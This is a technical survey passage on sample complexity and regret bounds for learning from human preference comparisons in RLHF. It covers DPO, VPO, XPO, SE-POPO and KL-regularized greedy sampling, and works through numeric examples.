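| Reward difference under the guess | True reward difference | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a response next to itself) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.000007 |

In both of the last two rows, the guess is wrong by one unit of reward, but the lopsided pair provides only about 1/8,000 as much information. The first row shows a difficulty that ordinary bandits don't have, because a gambler who pulls the best arm also learns about that arm.

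Using distributions of observations makes sense here because a learner that is given comparisons never observes a reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also explains that average rewards contain all the relevant information in an ordinary multi-armed bandit, but not in more general problems.

The original framework assumes that the learner observes its rewards. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) extends the decision-estimation coefficient to hidden rewards, which include the case where feedback consists of comparisons. Its theory is less precise, and it bounds the loss of the final decision instead of the regret along the way. The paper gives two problems with the same rewards and the same distances between models, where one takes about 1/ε rounds to solve to within ε and the other takes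 about 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, the first takes about 100 rounds and the second about 10,000. No measure that uses only rewards and distances can distinguish them. However, these examples are two-player games, and the Bradley-Terry model ties observations to rewards much more closely, so comparisons may avoid this gap.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues avoid designing a new algorithm for comparisons. They put a converter between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects numerical rewards. The converter picks one fixed response, y_0, and starts with all the candidate reward functions. When the algorithm requests the reward of a response y, the converter does the following:

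1. If it has already given a reward for y, it returns the same number.
2. If the remaining candidates agree on r(y) − r(y_0) to within a small tolerance, it returns that difference. Nobody has to judge anything.
3. Otherwise, it collects m comparisons of y with y_0 and finds the reward difference that matches the share of people who chose y.
4. It drops the candidates that fit these measured differences badly.

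Suppose the fixed response is C from the wine-stain example, and 88 out of 100 people prefer A to C. The converter returns log(88/12) = 1.99, which is A's reward relative to C. This relative reward is all the algorithm needs to find the best policy.

The eluder dimension D limits how often step 3 happens, because the converter collects comparisons only when the response could be a surprise. Each time takes a number of comparisons of order Dκ²/g², where g is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. The total number of labels is therefore of order

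D²κ²/g².

With D = 10, κ = 9.5 and g = 0.1, this is about 900,000 labels, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number doesn't depend on how many rewards the algorithm requests, so training could use a billion rewards without needing more labels.

The requirement that the algorithm tolerate errors is mild, because Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm tolerant. They replace each reward with a random value, either large or small, whose average equals the original reward. A slight error in the reward then changes only the probability of each value, and the values the algorithm receives over the whole run are unlikely to differ.

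A bigger practical problem is the choice of y_0, which Wang and colleagues obtain by running a random policy. For a language model, y_0 would then be a string of random tokens. Nearly everyone would prefer any sensible answer to that string, so the comparisons would provide almost no information about which answers are better. An ordinary answer from the reference policy would be a much better choice.

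Wang and colleagues also consider rankings of K responses. In theory, one ranking could contain several copies of y and y_0 and count as several independent comparisons, which would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about K. They doubt this would work, since a person is unlikely to judge each pair of copies independently.

### When no amount of data is enough

The converter has to know the link function. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can otherwise be impossible to determine, using an example in which chance affects the outcome. In a version of the example retold as a conversation, a chatbot can answer a vague question at once, which leads to a decent result. Or it can ask the user to clarify, which leads to an excellent result if the user replies and a bad one if the user gives up. People prefer the excellent result to the decent one 70% of the time, the decent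 one to the bad one 80% of the time, and the excellent one to the bad one 90.3% of the time.

Two different links fit these numbers exactly:

| Link function | Excellent | Decent | Bad | Average reward of asking, if 61% of users reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Straight line with a bend | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

Under the logistic link the chatbot should answer at once, and under the other it should ask. Even perfect knowledge of every preference and of how users behave doesn't settle which is right. (The published proof has the 61% and 39% the wrong way round, which would make answering at once better under both links. With the numbers swapped, the argument works.)

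In a second example, people always choose the better result and half the users reply. If the rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, asking has an average reward of −0.25. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, the average is +0.25, even though people make the same choices in both cases.

### Asking only when the best response is in doubt

The converter requests labels until it has estimated a response's reward fairly accurately, even if that response has no chance of being the best. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents AURORA, an algorithm that requests labels more selectively. It keeps a set of candidate functions, each of which predicts how people will compare any two responses. For each new prompt, it finds the best response according to each remaining candidate. If that response is the same for all of them, AURORA shows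 it twice and doesn't request a label. Otherwise, it picks two of these responses and requests a comparison.

For the wine stain, suppose some of the remaining candidates rank A first and the rest rank C first. The learner then draws its pair only from A and C. Once it has ruled out every candidate that ranks C first, it stops requesting labels for this prompt. The remaining candidates may still differ on how much better A is than B, or on whether B is better than C, but neither difference affects what the learner should show.

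AURORA also adapts how it draws the pair. At first, it is equally likely to draw any response still under consideration. If the total uncertainty over the labeled rounds passes a set limit, it starts to favor responses with better predicted results but still gives the others some chance. The two draws are independent, so it sometimes draws the same response twice and wastes the label.

This is efficient if the best response is clearly better than the others. If two responses are almost equally good, some candidates will keep disagreeing about which is better, and the learner will keep requesting labels for a choice that hardly matters. Searching the candidates efficiently is also difficult when they are neural networks.

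### Comparing whole trajectories

In a multi-step task, the learner sees a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The episode ends after H steps. Its states and actions form a trajectory, and a person compares two complete trajectories. Regret is now the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learner's policy, summed over T episodes.

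*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents an early method that runs two trajectories per round and collects one comparison between them. It describes each trajectory by how many times each action was taken in each state. If each combination of state and action has a fixed reward, the trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so the linear model applies with one weight per combination. But the learner can't choose a trajectory directly. It chooses a policy, and the resulting trajectory depends partly on chance.

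Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) also assumed linear rewards in *Dueling RL*, but for features of the whole trajectory. One such feature could be whether a user had to ask the same question twice, which can't be determined from any single step. To limit computation, Wu and Sun (2023) added random noise to the learner's estimates, which encourages exploration without a search through every plausible model.

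Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound for more general rewards. In each episode, their learner considers all the reward functions and all the models of the environment that fit the data well. It follows the policy with the highest predicted advantage over one fixed trajectory, and a person compares the result with that trajectory. The regret has two parts. One is the cost of learning how the environment responds to actions. The other, up to constants and logarithms, is

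Hκ√(T D log N).

In multi-step tasks, κ is a serious obstacle because it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as H, the number of steps. For twenty steps, κ is about 485 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a more local measure of the slope could avoid this growth. The 2026 bound achieves something similar for the leading term, but only for one-step problems.

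Like some of the one-step guarantees, this bound includes regret for only one of the two items compared and leaves out the fixed trajectory.

### Credit for individual steps

A judgment of a whole trajectory doesn't reveal which steps were good or bad. Chen, Jia and colleagues study when this matters in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their algorithm for comparisons follows the learner's current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. A person then compares the result with a trajectory that follows the reference policy throughout. By repeating this for every h from 1 to H, the learner finds out how much the early steps contributed.

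The number of comparisons needed for an error of ε is of order

C H³ log N / ε²,

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on how noisy people's choices are. C is the coverability of the task. It is small if a single mixture of situations could represent what every policy would encounter. In a one-step problem with K unrelated actions, trying all of them equally often gives C = K. Coverability doesn't depend on the rewards, so the result holds even for reward functions with a huge eluder dimension, as long as the learner can represent them and the associated predictions of future reward.

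If coverability is large, learning from only the outcome can take far more episodes than learning from feedback on each step. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the learner already knows how its actions affect the next state. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. With only the total reward, any learner needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d to get within 0.1 of the best policy. Each step's reward is easy to learn, but the total is as hard to learn as a ReLU unit. Comparing two totals gives the learner even less information than seeing the totals themselves.

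They also find a problem with the usual RLHF pipeline, which fits a reward function first and then plans with it. Many ways of dividing the total reward among the steps fit the data equally well. A learner that commits to a wrong one may keep returning to situations that never expose the mistake, and in the worst case it never finds a good policy. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward function and the predictions of future reward together, favoring optimistic combinations. This worst-case result doesn't show that the usual pipeline often fails this way.

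### What a conversation adds

For numerical outcomes in deterministic tasks, such as writing a single response token by token, Chen, Jia and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that doesn't have to learn a separate reward function. In a conversation, the user's replies are partly random and the learner doesn't know their probabilities, so this simplification doesn't apply.

A low bound on one-step regret also doesn't guarantee good results over a whole conversation. Suppose a user writes only "How do I get a stain out?" General advice earns a reward of 1. Asking about the fabric and the stain earns 2 if the user replies, which 80% do, and 0 otherwise. Asking therefore earns 1.6 on average, so the chatbot should ask. But people who judge only the first message may prefer the general advice, because the question alone doesn't help them remove the stain. A learner trained on those judgments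 would have no one-step regret if it always gave the advice, yet it would lose an average of 0.6 per conversation, or about 6,000 over 10,000 conversations. More feedback of the same kind would not reduce this loss.

Comparing whole conversations corrects the objective but makes each label less informative. If the chatbot asks a question and the user gives up, the conversation will probably lose the comparison even though asking was the right decision. The learner needs enough conversations to average out both this kind of bad luck and the randomness in people's judgments. Annotators also have to read two full conversations for each label, and a live user would have to go through the same conversation twice to compare them.

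## Why do lopsided preferences make learning slow?

Many of the bounds so far contain κ, which grows exponentially with the reward range R_max. This growth comes partly from how theorists prove the bounds, but a learner can need exponentially many comparisons if it keeps comparing its responses with much worse ones. Some methods for language models do this because they take one response in every pair from the reference policy.

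### Comparing with a weak opponent

Suppose a student asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. A clear proof is an excellent response with reward 10, a correct but clumsy proof is a good response with reward 8, and a proof that doesn't work is a poor response with reward 0. In the Bradley-Terry model, the excellent response beats the poor one 99.995% of the time, and the good response beats it 99.966% of the time. After comparing each of them with the poor response a thousand times, the learner would most likely have seen two thousand wins and no losses.

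The table shows how much a better opponent helps. The last column gives the number of times each response must be compared against the opponent for the gap between the responses' win rates to be twice its standard error.

| Opponent's reward | Excellent response wins | Good response wins | Comparisons of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 99.966% | about 18,000 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% | about 330 |
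| 6 | 98.2% | 88.1% | about 48 |
| 8 | 88.1% | 50% | about 10 |

When the opponent is far below both responses, the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart grows exponentially, by a factor of about e for each extra unit of distance. Comparing the excellent response directly with the good one takes far fewer. The majority of 11 such comparisons would favor the excellent response 99.9% of the time.

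The same problem appears in regret proofs, as Chen and colleagues explain in their work on avoiding exp(R_max) scaling. The proofs convert errors in the estimated win rates into errors in reward by dividing by the slope of the link function. For a pair whose rewards differ by R_max, this multiplies the error by about e^R_max. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be common in practice, for example when a question has a single correct answer and nearly everyone prefers it to a wrong one.

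The linear methods described earlier can avoid weak opponents because they choose both responses from those that could still be the best. But these methods and their extensions to general rewards require searches that are not feasible for a large language model, so researchers have looked for methods that only change how the model is trained.

### The reward inside a language model

The methods below build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. The usual pipeline fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it. DPO combines these steps by using the policy itself as the reward model. It starts from the formula for the policy that is best under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

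r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less likely. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. DPO can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss:

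L(π) = −Σ_s log σ(β log[π(y_s⁺|x_s) / π_ref(y_s⁺|x_s)] − β log[π(y_s⁻|x_s) / π_ref(y_s⁻|x_s)]).

In the wine-stain example with β = 1, the best policy changed the probabilities of A, B and C from a third each to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The implicit rewards are the logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability, which are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each is one unit lower than the one before, as with the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

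In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, collects a judgment on them and minimizes the loss again. This is passive exploration, and it fails if the reference policy almost never produces the best response. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with only two responses that shows this failure. With some fixed probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. OpenAI found that roughly these values of β worked best for its instruction-following models.

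This failure has a different cause from the one with a weak opponent. Here the learner never tries the best response, and the delay is exponential in 1/β. With a weak opponent, the learner may try the best response thousands of times without identifying it as the best, and the delay is exponential in R_max.

### Adding optimism to DPO

An optimistic learner should prefer reward functions that predict a high value, as long as they fit the data. For a language model, the natural measure of that value is the maximum of reward minus the KL penalty, which equals β log Z(x), as shown earlier. But comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the learner could add 100, or any larger number, to every reward and raise this value by the same amount without changing the fit to the data.

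Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, fix the constant with a calibration policy, π_cal. They require that the average reward of its responses be zero. Averaging the formula for the reward over these responses then gives

β log Z = −β × average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over y drawn from π_cal.

A policy therefore implies a high value if it makes the calibration responses less likely than the reference policy does. For the wine stain, we use the reference policy for calibration and shift the rewards to 1, 0 and −1 so that they average zero. The three log ratios then average −0.31, so the implied value is 0.31.

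This turns optimism into a small change to the DPO loss. Cen and colleagues' method, VPO, minimizes

L(π) + αβ × average of log π(y|x) over y drawn from π_cal,

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The learner never has to calculate how uncertain each reward is, which would be very hard for a large network. The intuition is that if the calibration responses become less likely, others must become more likely, and the learner tries those unless the data already count against them.

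VPO draws both responses from the current policy. For linear rewards with d features, its KL-regularized regret is at most of order

e^(R_max + R_max/(2β)) √(wdT),

where w is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the calibration policy and the reference policy give to the same response. (Cen and colleagues call this ratio κ, but it has nothing to do with the slope of the link function.) The √T is the usual rate, but the exponential factor is enormous when β is small. With a reward range of 2 and β = 0.1, it is e^12, or about 163,000. For ten features, the bound then exceeds any possible loss for more than ten billion rounds.

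Cen and colleagues tested VPO on small artificial problems, including one with ten responses whose rewards lay between 0 and 1. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. But they set β to 1 in that test, so neither exponential factor would have been large.

XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, uses nearly the same bonus. It lowers the probabilities of responses that came from the reference policy. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues consider this important, because drawing both from the current policy can prevent the learner from exploring when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. After T rounds, the best policy found loses at most about

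(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C log N / T),

leaving out powers of log T. N is the number of candidate policies, C is the coverability from the previous section, and V_max limits the size of the implicit reward. The bound has no exponential in 1/β, unlike VPO's, and the reference policy doesn't have to cover the best responses. The cost is e^(2R_max), which becomes e^(4R_max) in the number of comparisons. This is about 3,000 for a reward range of 2 and 2.4 × 10^17 for a range of 10. Xie and colleagues describe the exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

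XPO's loss may be hard to minimize. The bonus makes it non-convex even for simple policies, so training can end in a suboptimal solution. Xie and colleagues expect this to get worse as β shrinks.

A third method, SELM, appeared at about the same time in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024). It also adds an optimism term when fitting the reward, and it improved language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues point out that it came without a guarantee on the number of samples. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) treat XPO and SELM as versions of the same idea, with the reference policy used for calibration.

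### When optimism picks the wrong pairs

Li and Yan show that these exponential factors are partly real. They argue that the bonus encourages responses whose reward is uncertain relative to the calibration policy, but a comparison reduces uncertainty only about the relative reward of the two responses compared. If the learner compares the wrong pair, its uncertainty remains and it keeps making the same choice.

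Their example for VPO has three responses and no prompts. One response has reward 1, and the other two have reward 0. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, and the calibration policy gives more than half its probability to the best response. VPO starts from the uniform policy, so there is a 4/9 chance that neither response in the first round is the best.

If that happens, the record contains no information about the best response. Since the calibration policy mostly produces that response, the learner measures the other rewards relative to it. The most optimistic reward function consistent with the record then puts the two bad responses as far above the best one as the learner's assumptions allow. The next policy gives the best response a probability of at most 1/(2 + e^(R_max/β)), where R_max is the largest reward difference the learner considers possible. With R_max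 = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 1 in 22,000.

The learner then keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other. With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, its policy remains at least 1/2 below the optimum for the first e^(R_max/β)/2 rounds. That is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and 240 million for β = 0.05.

The proof for this example would not apply if the calibration policy were uniform, like the reference policy. Cen and colleagues used the reference policy for calibration in their artificial tests. The example shows that the exponential in VPO's bound is unavoidable for some calibration policies that VPO permits, but not for all of them.

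An obvious repair is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, as XPO does with the reference policy. The comparison then addresses the right uncertainty. But the weak opponent is now a problem, and Li and Yan's other example has the same structure as the irrationality proof. The rewards are R_max, R_max − 2 and 0. The reference policy gives the poor response a probability of 1 − 2/m and each of the others 1/m, where m measures how badly the reference policy matches people's preferences. (Li and Yan call it κ, which is yet another use of that letter.)

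In an example with R_max = 10 and m = 10,000, the reference policy nearly always supplies the poor response, which nearly always loses. As long as the record contains only wins over the poor response, the learner assigns the highest possible reward to both the excellent and the good response and writes them equally often. At β = 0.1, the learner loses about 0.93 units per round this way, even though a few direct comparisons would show which of the two is better.

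Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the loss is at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to the smaller of m and e^R_max/2. In this example, that means 10,000 rounds. The probability bound is low because they count only runs in which the opponent is always the poor response and never wins. A typical run would not be much more informative, since the reference policy would supply one of the other two responses only about twice in 10,000 rounds.

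### Letting the opponent improve

Li and Yan propose using the learner's own recent policies instead of a fixed one. In each round, their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It then uses the current policy for calibration when it computes the next one. The comparisons stay informative because the previous policy improves along with the current one.

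For a fixed list of K responses without prompts, and with no KL penalty, regret is of order

(K^(3/2) R_max^(3/2) + K² R_max) √T,

up to logarithmic factors. With a KL penalty, they assume that whenever people strongly prefer one response to another, the reference policy favors the worse one by at most a factor of m. Regret then grows like

m^β T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in K, R_max and log T, plus a separate term for how strong "strongly" has to be. For β = 0.1, the exponent of T is 0.524, so T = 1,000,000 gives about 1,390 instead of the 1,000 that √T gives. A mismatch of 10,000 multiplies this by only 2.5. For β = 1, the exponent rises to 2/3. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate in T is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factors.

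The bound doesn't account for prompts or similarities between responses, so it has little direct bearing on language models. Its K² factor alone makes it meaningless when the options are all possible texts.

### Improving the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues developed a related method, SE-POPO, which does allow prompts. It starts with the reference policy as the opponent, keeps each opponent for a stage of T rounds, and then uses the policy it has learned as the next opponent.

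SE-POPO also changes the bonus so that it favors reward functions that predict a high probability of beating the current opponent. The bonuses in VPO and XPO favor those that predict a high reward. Against the poor proof, raising a response's estimated reward from 8 to 10 adds two units to a bonus based on reward but only 0.0003 to one based on win probability. The learner therefore gains little from pursuing a distinction that its comparisons can't reveal. It learns to beat the opponent nearly as often as the best response would. The guarantee for one stage, measured in win probability, is of order √(dT log N), where N is now the number of candidate reward functions. It doesn't contain R_max, though it has another term that grows with β.

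Suppose that after the first stage the learner's win rate is within 0.1 of the best response's. The best response almost always beats the poor proof, so the learner beats it about 90% of the time, a lead of about 2.2 units. The next stage starts from that higher level. The argument relies on a gain of only one unit per stage, so it needs about R_max stages to find an opponent that is usually within one unit of the best response. The rule in the section on regret then applies, and a loss in reward is at most 20R_max times the loss in win probability.

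The full method finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of comparisons of order

d R_max^7 log N / ε².

The seventh power comes from several errors that multiply. Converting win rates into rewards contributes a factor of R_max, the errors can accumulate over R_max stages, and the loss on a prompt whose opponent is still too weak can be as large as R_max. The final error is thus proportional to R_max³/√T, where T is the length of a stage. Reducing it to order ε requires stages of length order R_max^6/ε², and there are R_max stages, so the total is of order R_max^7/ε².

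The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features of the prompt and the two responses. This is a strong assumption, and a linear reward model doesn't imply it, because the Bradley-Terry model passes the difference in rewards through the nonlinear curve σ. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity, similar to the eluder dimension, but they don't show how large this measure is for ordinary reward models. The standard eluder dimension can grow with κ, so this measure might reintroduce the exponential factor. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so it applies to maximizing plain reward, not to keeping the model close to its reference policy.

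### When is the seventh power smaller?

R_max^7 eventually becomes smaller than any exponential in R_max, but it is already large for modest reward ranges. The table compares it with the factors by which other bounds multiply the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to κ² for a regret of κd√T and to κ for a regret of d√(κT).

| R_max | SE-POPO, R_max^7 | One-pass linear method, κ | MaxInP, κ² | XPO, e^(4R_max) |
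|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 9.5 | 91 | 2,981 |
| 5 | 78,125 | 150 | 22,600 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 10 million | 22,000 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| 25 | 6.1 × 10^9 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

R_max^7 is smaller than XPO's factor for every reward range, even without the extra powers of R_max in XPO's bound. Among ranges of 2 or more, it is smaller than MaxInP's factor only above about 6.6, where people pick the worse response about once in 700 comparisons. It is smaller than the one-pass linear method's factor only above about 21.5, where they do so once in two billion comparisons. Nobody could measure such a preference directly, but smaller reward differences can add up to a range this large. If each response in a chain of ten steps beats the next 90% of the time, the chain spans 22 units.

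The comparison is rough, because the bounds have different constants and rest on different assumptions about what is linear. But it qualifies Chen and colleagues' claim that their bound significantly improves on all earlier ones. SE-POPO's guarantee is much better than those of other methods that work with language models, but it is better than that of the best linear method only when preferences are extremely lopsided.

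### What happened on Llama-3-8B

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and DPO on a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B that had only had supervised training. Each method went through three rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining. A separate reward model took the place of human judges. After the third round, the results were:

| Measure | SE-POPO | XPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on new prompts of the same kind | 73.3% | 73.0% | 72.4% |
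| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 40.1% | 38.2% | 36.1% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.39 | 8.21 | 8.28 |
| Answer length compared with DPO | +4.5% | +3.9% | – |

The win rates in the first row come from the same reward model that supplied the training judgments, and SE-POPO leads DPO there by just under one percentage point. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are public chat benchmarks judged by a different language model. SE-POPO leads DPO by four points on AlpacaEval, but Chen and colleagues chose the bonus strength for both SE-POPO and XPO by trying five values and looking at AlpacaEval results. This gave both methods an advantage over DPO on that benchmark, because DPO has no bonus to tune. On nine academic tests, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

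Chen and colleagues attribute the longer answers to the bonus, which lowers the probability of the opponent's responses and so tends to favor longer ones. SE-POPO's full bonus has another term that should counteract this. They left it out because computing it requires generating new responses during training, which was too slow, and they proved that omitting it changes little if β is small enough.

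The experiment departs from the theory in other ways too. Both responses in each pair came from the current model, so SE-POPO had no separate opponent that stayed fixed for a stage. The reference policy changed to the latest model after every round, and SE-POPO and XPO both ran without the bonus in the third round. The experiment therefore essentially compared two shapes of bonus, one of which levels off, and didn't test whether staged opponents remove the exponential factor.

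A smaller experiment is more relevant to that question. Chen and colleagues ran DPO without any bonus and changed only the opponent. In one version both responses came from the current model, and in the other one of them came from the initial model. They seem to have swapped the two average rewards for the third round in their table, which lists −2.63 for the version with two current responses and −0.02 for the other. Their main results give −0.02 for ordinary DPO, which uses two current responses, and their text says that the version with the initial model hardly improved. With the two numbers exchanged, the results are:

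| Source of the two responses | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current model | 87.0% | 91.2% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| Current and initial model | 86.8% | 89.4% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

By the third round, the win rates differ by less than two points, while the average rewards differ by 2.6 units on the reward model's scale. Between the two rounds, the version with the weak opponent gained 1.5 units and the other gained 3.3, so the weak opponent cut the improvement by more than half.

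## Does staying close to a reference model remove the need to explore?

Staying close to a reference model removes only part of the need to explore. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes the learner keep some randomness in its answers, and this randomness can replace deliberate exploration. KL-regularized regret then grows like log T, even for a learner that always acts on its current best estimate. But the bound for such a learner contains a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. At the penalties developers use for language models, this bound is too large to guarantee anything useful unless the reference policy already gives good responses a reasonable chance.

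### Why small errors cost so little

As shown earlier, playing a policy π for one round adds β KL(π ‖ π*_β) to the KL-regularized regret, where π*_β is the best policy under the penalty. Suppose the learner has estimated rewards r̂ and uses the policy π̂ that would be best if they were right. Let h(y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) be the error for response y. Both policies reweight the same reference probabilities, so their ratio depends only on the errors:

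π̂(y|x) / π*_β(y|x) = e^(h(y)/β) × E[e^(−h/β)],

where E is the average over responses drawn from π̂. Taking the logarithm, averaging over π̂ and multiplying by β gives

regret in the round = E[h] + β log E[e^(−h/β)].

For small errors, the second term is close to −E[h] + Var(h)/(2β). The average error cancels, which leaves

regret in the round ≈ Var(h)/(2β).

The regret is therefore proportional to the square of the errors. An error that raises all rewards equally adds no regret, which is helpful because such an error can't be detected from comparisons.

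In the wine-stain example with β = 1, a learner that overrates B by 0.2 and is right about A and C loses 0.0039 per round. If it overrates B by 0.1, it loses 0.00096, about a quarter as much.

Under π*_β, the reward minus the penalty, r*(x, y) − β log[π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], equals β log Z(x) for every response y. Moving a little probability from one response to another therefore barely changes the objective. Without the penalty, a small error can make the learner switch completely between two nearly tied responses, and the loss can be as large as the error.

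Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t. The sum of 1/√t over 10,000 rounds is about 198, while the sum of 1/t is about 9.8. Over a million rounds, the sums are about 2,000 and 14.4.

This advantage appears only when the errors are small compared with β. If the errors are ±0.1 and β is 0.01, the formula gives a loss of up to 0.5, but errors of that size can't cause a loss above 0.2. The learner first has to measure rewards to within about β, which takes on the order of 1/β² observations of each response. With K responses, that is K/β² rounds, which explains why regret in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* grows like √(KT) when β is below about √(K/T).

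### From fewer samples to logarithmic regret

Most earlier theorists had studied the penalized objective with methods designed for plain reward, which hid this advantage. According to *Near-Optimal Regret*, Tiapkin and colleagues were the first to show it, in 2023, for multi-step tasks in which only the final policy counts. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, gave the first such result for contextual bandits and extended it to comparisons. To get within ε of the best policy, older bounds for these problems required on the order of 1/ε² samples. Theirs requires

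max(q/β², 1/(βε)) × log N,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and q measures how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. More exactly, take any two candidates and any response. The square of their disagreement about that response is at most q times their average squared disagreement on responses from the reference policy.

Their learner collects data in two stages, first from the reference policy and then from the policy it has learned. Poor coverage lengthens only the first stage. With q = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 10,000 samples before multiplying by log N, compared with a million for 1/ε². They also prove a lower bound showing that the penalty can save samples only when ε is below about β.

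In 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage assumption by using optimism. Their learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward and then uses the policy that would be best for these inflated rewards. The proof resembles the one for the linear method MaxInP, which ended with a √T bound because the loss in each round was proportional to the uncertainty. With the penalty, the loss is proportional to the squared uncertainty, and the squares add up to only about log T per feature. For a class with eluder dimension D, the regret is of order

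(D/β) log(NT).

Older proofs had missed this by discarding the part of the calculation that contained the penalty.

The 2025 result is for direct ratings. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) prove a bound of the same form for an optimistic learner that receives comparisons. For K responses without prompts and with direct ratings, *Near-Optimal Regret* shows that regret of order (K/β) log T is unavoidable in the worst case, as long as the penalty is strong enough. An optimistic learner comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. But with nine responses and β = 0.1, (K/β) log T falls below √(KT) only after about 120,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

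### Acting on the best guess

The optimistic methods need to know how uncertain every reward is, which is very hard to calculate for a large network. Wu and colleagues prove that logarithmic regret is possible without this. In each round, their greedy algorithm does the following:

1. It draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. A person chooses between them.
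3. It fits the rewards by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
4. It uses the policy that would be best under the penalty if those rewards were right.

"Greedy" means that the learner takes its estimates at face value. It still draws its responses at random, and the penalty limits how far their probabilities can move. If all estimated rewards are between 0 and 1, then e^(r̂/β) is between 1 and e^(1/β). The total Z(x) is an average of these numbers, so it is in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives the central lemma:

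e^(−1/β) ≤ π̂(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

The learner always gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, however wrong its estimates are. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each of three responses a probability of one third, every response keeps a probability of at least 12%. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, a greedy learner can permanently stop choosing the best response.

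In the proof, the exact version of the second-order formula measures the errors under a policy somewhere between the learner's and the best one, but the data come from the policies the learner has used. Optimism solves this problem because, if all the estimated rewards are too high, the bound on the loss is largest when the errors are measured under the learner's own policy. A greedy learner's estimates aren't guaranteed to be too high, so the proof has to convert errors from one policy to another. By the lemma, the probabilities that two such policies assign to any response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β).

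Wang and colleagues give a short way to finish. With high probability, the squared errors of the current estimate, averaged under each past policy and added up over all past rounds, come to no more than a constant times log(NT). In round t, the average over past rounds is therefore of order log(NT)/t. Converting to the policy in the formula multiplies this by at most e^(2/β), so the loss in round t is at most of order

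(1/β) e^(2/β) log(NT) / t.

Adding up 1/t gives the logarithm:

total regret ≤ constant × (1/β) e^(2/β) log T log(NT).

This bound has log T where Wu and colleagues' bound has the eluder dimension, which measures how often the learner can encounter a response that its past data predict poorly. The eluder dimension doesn't appear here because every past policy gave every response some probability, so no response is completely unfamiliar.

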